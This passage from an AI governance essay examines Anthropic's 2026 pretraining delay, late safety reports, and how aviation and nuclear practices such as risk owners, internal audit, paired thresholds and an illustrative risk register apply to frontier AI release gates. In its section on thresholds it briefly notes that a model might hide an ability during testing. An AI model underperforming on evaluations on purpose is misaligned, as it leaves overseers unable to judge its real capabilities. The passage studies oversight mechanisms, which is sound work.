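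Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company may lose as much progress in six weeks now as it would have lost in 12 weeks then.

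Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

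Six weeks and three days can both be reasonable figures, because Amodei was describing the sacrifice to Anthropic and the forecasters were estimating the effect on the world. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors can carry on, so a large sacrifice for one company may barely affect when dangerous models arrive. This supports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company achieves little, but it also means that Anthropic's delay is not much of a substitute for rules that apply to everyone.

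Amodei now proposes that the law block the training or deployment of models above certain capabilities unless safety and security have improved to match. This is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every company. It also partly addresses GovAI's complaint that Anthropic wasn't pressing hard enough for regulation.

#### Objections to the 14-day wait

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the wait of 14 days per model generation is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he imagines that AI systems start to improve themselves and need six more generations to reach extreme capabilities. The rule would then add 84 days in total.

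Another problem is that the rule exempts research on alignment, security and safety. A lot of work makes models both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides how to classify each project. It could reduce this problem by counting evenly mixed work as capability research, as it does in its figures on computing power.

Amodei presents the two-week wait as an experiment and a first small step. It is easier to defend as an experiment, because it should show whether a company can keep staff from using their best tool for that long. For outsiders to judge the result, Anthropic would need to publish how many people asked for exceptions and how many it granted.

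#### Whether outsiders can check the delay

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The post adds that Anthropic still released the products customers pay for, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November.

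The same post contains some evidence in Anthropic's favour. It reports that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect model weights from theft. Companies can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus, so the delay is probably real and not invented for a November essay.

Anthropic's share price is not a reliable measure of what the delay cost. It rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

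The blog also mentions a longer delay that received less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic started holding back the model in the same month it removed its promise to pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it does not. This inconsistency is what one would expect if the decisions depend more on its leaders' judgement than on a fixed rule.

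### Late reports and outside reviews

Safety reports are a simpler test, because anyone can compare the publication date with the release date. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing it as experimental. It published the safety report about three weeks later, too late for outsiders to use it to question the release beforehand. xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework and published one in August.

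If a company can launch without a finished report, the report is not a condition of release, and the people writing it have little power to delay the launch. A late report doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests, though, because staff may have finished them and been slow to write up the results.

Disputes about compliance are now also legal disputes. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that OpenAI rejected the claim. Outsiders usually have to argue such cases from a company's published documents because they can't see the meeting where it made the release decision.

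An independent check of procedures could settle some of these disputes. Anthropic's policy provides for one about once a year, but METR's best-known work at Anthropic and OpenAI had other purposes. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was improving its models, and it studied what the agents did at OpenAI. Both projects show that companies can give outsiders access to sensitive material, which weakens the argument that reviewing release decisions would be impractical.

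### Telling a working gate from a convenient delay

A company might delay a model because its chips are late or its engineers have found an ordinary fault, then describe the delay as caution. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI did this in these cases, but outsiders would struggle to tell.

Suppose that companies with a working gate delay 30% of their models for safety, and that companies without one delay 20% for other reasons and call it safety. Someone who thought it equally likely that a company had a working gate would, after one announced delay, raise that estimate only to 60% (0.3 ÷ 0.5). The details of a delay are therefore more informative than the fact that it happened:

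| Decision | Had the company published a limit beforehand? | What changed | How far outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Yes, a level of capability | The release was about a week late | Mostly from press interviews |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Yes for capability, but not for how good the safeguards had to be | OpenAI paused some training, added monitoring and restricted access | Customers can see the restrictions, but only OpenAI can confirm the pauses |
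| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 2026 | No | The start moved from November to January | The prospectus supports it, but only Anthropic knows the original plan |

Astra is the strongest of these cases because OpenAI had published the definition of Critical long before it had a model that might qualify, its own tests produced an unwelcome result, and it restricted the product in ways customers could notice. The case is weakest at the final approval, where OpenAI judged its own safeguards against a standard with no fixed limit. The evidence suggests that OpenAI's gate can slow and reshape a release, but it can't show that the gate would stop one.

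Anthropic's delay to pretraining may well have cost the company more than its week of tests in 2025, but it is weaker evidence of a gate. No published limit required the delay, so Amodei could have decided against it without breaking a promise. January will be a modest test of whether the delay works as a gate. If Anthropic extends it, the company could name the security or alignment target it missed, and if pretraining starts on time, it could publish the results it found satisfactory.

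## Which practices carry over to AI release decisions

AI companies have made too few well-documented release decisions for anyone to compare companies that have strong owners, budgets and gates with those that don't, so the case for copying older industries rests on analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, argues that a poor match can still be informative. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to know why.

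### The case for borrowing

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) base their detailed proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company would first set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally as the probability of a stated amount of harm. American aviation rules, for instance, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The company would then set limits in pairs, one for how dangerous a model is, measured for example by its score on a hacking test, and one for how well the safeguards work, measured for example by how often people get past them. Each pair forms an if-then rule of the kind that Stelling and colleagues recommend, and the company would pause if the safeguards fell short.

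Under this proposal, a senior manager owns each risk. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges the owners but does not make the risk decisions. The company also keeps an up-to-date risk register that lists each risk's owner, measurements and safeguards, along with a plan that includes dates and resources. The paired limits serve as the decision gate.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett of GovAI suggests that the leader of each research project should manage its risks, under the executive in charge of research or products. He advises against splitting the top job between executives because that dilutes responsibility. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he proposes adding auditors who report to the board. The chief risk officer would tell the board how large a risk is, and the auditors would tell it how reliable that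 estimate is. The auditors could sit in on meetings and interview staff to find out whether people were following the safety framework in practice or only meeting its formal requirements. Seven of the 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit.

Schuett acknowledges that he found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although in a large 2015 survey three quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Even good evidence from banks might not apply to AI companies, which do more research and create a wider range of risks.

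David Robinson made a more urgent case in an essay for The Atlantic after he left OpenAI. He accepts that releasing models and fixing problems as they appeared worked well for chatbots, but thinks it is too risky for agents that act in the world. He wants AI companies to resemble airports and nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box, where other checks stop the mistake from causing a disaster.

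Robinson's point about redundancy shows a weakness in relying on a single owner. Naming one person makes it clear who must answer for a commitment, but that person can be tired too. A company therefore needs one owner for each commitment and more than one check on that owner's work.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* includes two recommendations: companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and they need new science to make sure that much more capable models will behave safely when nobody is watching. The second recommendation limits how much the first can achieve, because experts from other fields cannot supply science that does not exist yet.

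### Time and evidence

A submarine takes years to build, so a few weeks of inspection hardly affect the schedule. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 110 days between major AI releases. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, or 38% to 51% of that time. The short cycle weakens the resource link most, because a budget that covers one careful test may have to cover several.

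Campos and colleagues propose doing most of the risk management work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to cut corners. At that stage, staff can describe the likely dangers, set limits and predict which ones the model will cross. Once the model is trained, they still have to test it and look for dangers they did not predict. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing arrangements that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, about once a year, and auditing model tests more often.

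Those surprises are a bigger problem for AI than for most engineering. A shipyard in the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme knows what a bad weld looks like, but Schuett notes that AI developers sometimes discover what a model can do long after releasing it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that other industries can offer firm guarantees because they build their technology from first principles, and calls for research into AI models that developers can prove safe. Until such models exist, a decision gate can only rule out dangers that somebody thought to test for.

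The proposed adjustment is open-ended testing, in which specialists search for dangers that nobody has listed. Campos and colleagues want these testers to have enough time and access to the model, and want the company to revise its limits if the testers find a new danger. Few companies promise this, and most scored near zero on it in Stelling and colleagues' comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not even systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

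Thresholds for known dangers are also hard to set. Aviation regulators have records of flight hours and failures, but no such record exists for attacks with a weapon that an AI model might one day help someone build. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A model might also hide an ability during a test. Campos and colleagues recommend estimating the most a model could do, having outsiders check the tests, and asking experts how far a given score would raise the chance of real harm. They admit that this increase is still hard to quantify. A gate's numerical limit may therefore look more exact than it is, but it at least lets outsiders see when a company loosens it.

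### Before and after release

An AI system, unlike an aircraft, can do serious harm before release, so a single gate at release is not enough. Campos and colleagues propose repeating the tests throughout training, after set increases in computing power and at fixed intervals. Gomez and colleagues warn that thorough audits may not be feasible for unreleased models that change quickly. Auditing the systems around the models, such as access controls, activity logs and alarms, may be more practical because those systems change more slowly.

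A British duty holder can ground an unsafe fleet of military aircraft, but nobody can recall an AI model's weights once they are published. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) observes that nuclear technology needs rare materials and complex facilities, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are out. The inability to recall weights weakens risk acceptance and waivers in particular, since both work best when the company can reverse its decision. A sensible rule would be to offer a model online first and allow no waivers for downloadable weights. Thieves can bypass the release gate by stealing the weights, so Campos and colleagues also want targets for security against theft, checked by outsiders.

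### Power inside and outside the company

Several AI companies are run by their founders, and the owner of a safety commitment or a risk officer who depends on a founder for the job may find it hard to say no. Schuett proposes an auditor who reports to the board, because part-time directors otherwise know mainly what executives tell them. He cites the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. Board members reportedly believed Altman had withheld information and lied to them, and several later had to leave. Schuett doubts anyone can say what an auditor would have changed. Better information might have made the board's case more convincing, but it would not have given the directors the support of staff and investors.

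Competition makes it harder for a company to stop at a gate. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and safety work can increase the risk if it encourages companies to deploy immature systems sooner. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the tolerable risk for everyone, as they do in aviation. For now the companies mostly supervise themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised the White House that they would "self-police" AI development. It also reports that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction".

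Even a common rule needs inspectors, and few people know both auditing and AI. This shortage weakens all three mechanisms, because outsiders cannot easily confirm that an owner has authority, that the budgeted money arrived or that a gate was closed. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside experts and can withhold the most sensitive material from them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California still needs to strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate AI systems under its new law.

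### A register entry in full

The invented company that promised to test its safeguards against biological weapons could record the promise in its risk register like this. All numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Before each release, specialists spend four weeks trying to defeat the safeguards and a fifth week retesting the repairs |
| Owner | Head of safeguards |
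| Deputy | The senior tester, who takes over with the same powers if the owner is away or leaves |
| Staff | Six specialists for five weeks, or 30 staff weeks per release |
| Computing power | 20,000 chip-hours per release, reserved before training starts |
| Budget line | "Safeguard testing", separate from the product budget. $300,000 per release (30 staff weeks at $8,000 and 20,000 chip-hours at $3) |
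| Evidence required | At least 300 varied attempts on the final, repaired version, with no successes |
| Who approves release | The chief executive, after reading the test report |
| Who may grant a waiver | Only the chief executive, in writing, after advice from the chief risk officer. The board's risk committee sees it before release. No waivers for downloadable weights |
| When a waiver lapses | 14 days after release. If the evidence is still incomplete, the company withdraws the model |
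| When the entry reopens | Every year, or as soon as the company plans more than four releases a year |

The figure of 300 attempts is based on a 1% success rate. At that rate, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. It is weaker evidence that the system would withstand a determined attacker, who needs to find only one trick that works and can then repeat it.

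The last row matters because the other numbers assume a new model every 12 weeks. Suppose competition shortens that to four weeks, and the testers work 48 weeks a year:

| | New model every 12 weeks | New model every 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 4 | 12 |
| Weeks of testing needed | 20 | 60 |
| Staff weeks needed | 120 | 360 |
| Staff weeks six testers can supply | 288 | 288 |
| Chip-hours needed | 80,000 | 240,000 |
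| Annual cost | $1.2 million | $3.6 million |

On the faster schedule, the testers fall another week behind with every release. The twelfth model would wait 11 weeks for its test to begin and could not go on sale until 16 weeks after it was finished. A company under pressure is unlikely to accept that delay and would probably drop the fifth week, when testers check whether the repairs work. All 12 models would then need a waiver, and the test would in practice last four weeks, although the register would still list five.

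Hiring more testers solves only part of the problem. With a second team for the weeks when tests overlap, the company could release a model every four weeks, but each would still be five weeks old at release. Each model's test results would also arrive a week after the next model was finished, too late to influence that next model's training.

Preparing early, as Campos and colleagues recommend, helps more. Suppose testers spend two of the five weeks designing attacks and setting up equipment, and can use the same preparation for three models in a row. Preparation then takes 48 staff weeks a year (4 × 2 × 6) and testing takes 216 (12 × 3 × 6). The total, 264, is within the 288 available, and testing delays each model by three weeks instead of five. The saving disappears if a model has a surprising new ability and the testers have to start again.

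The company could also give small upgrades a shorter test, but it would have to compare each new model with the last fully tested one. Suppose it requires a full test after a 20% improvement, and each model is 10% better than the one before. Every second release would then get a full test, because two 10% improvements compound to 21%. If the company compared each model only with the one before, it would never do another full test.

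### Three objections

#### It becomes paperwork

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it failed to fix known weaknesses, and hackers exploited them. Gomez and colleagues use the case to show that an audit of documents and committees can miss what is happening in the computer systems. An AI company could similarly fill in every row of its risk register without letting it affect the work.

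The best safeguard against false paperwork is to make a model's release depend on the entries. If the computing system blocks release to customers until the test results are attached, an empty field delays the launch. Auditors can then pick a few entries and check whether the testers listed exist and what they did. This can't guarantee good tests, but it makes false paperwork harder to produce than a signature.

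#### It creates scapegoats

A chief executive could appoint a head of safeguards, refuse her the testers she asks for and dismiss her when something goes wrong. Schuett expects some people to resist auditors who might find flaws in their work, especially if they could be personally liable for mistakes.

The worked entry would give her some protection, because the budget shows what the company promised her and a waiver shows who decided to proceed without the evidence. But someone outside the management chain has to be able to read the entry. Campos and colleagues also make senior managers the risk owners, which makes it harder to blame a junior tester for a decision made several levels above.

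#### It slows useful safety work

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because seeing how people use and misuse released models helps the company make later ones safe. A strict gate would delay that learning. Audits also take time from the people doing the safety work, who have to give interviews and find documents. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months.

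According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's argument subtly favours release unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. That would put the burden of proof on those who want to wait. Robinson's distinction between chatbots and agents also matters because learning from mistakes is reasonable only while the mistakes are survivable.

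The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A company can learn a lot by releasing a model online to a few hundred vetted users, with monitoring and a way to withdraw it, and require the full test only before wider access. The loss of safety staff's time is harder to avoid. If audits take one day a week from each of the six testers, the company loses the equivalent of more than one full-time tester, and it should hire a replacement or record the lost time in the register.
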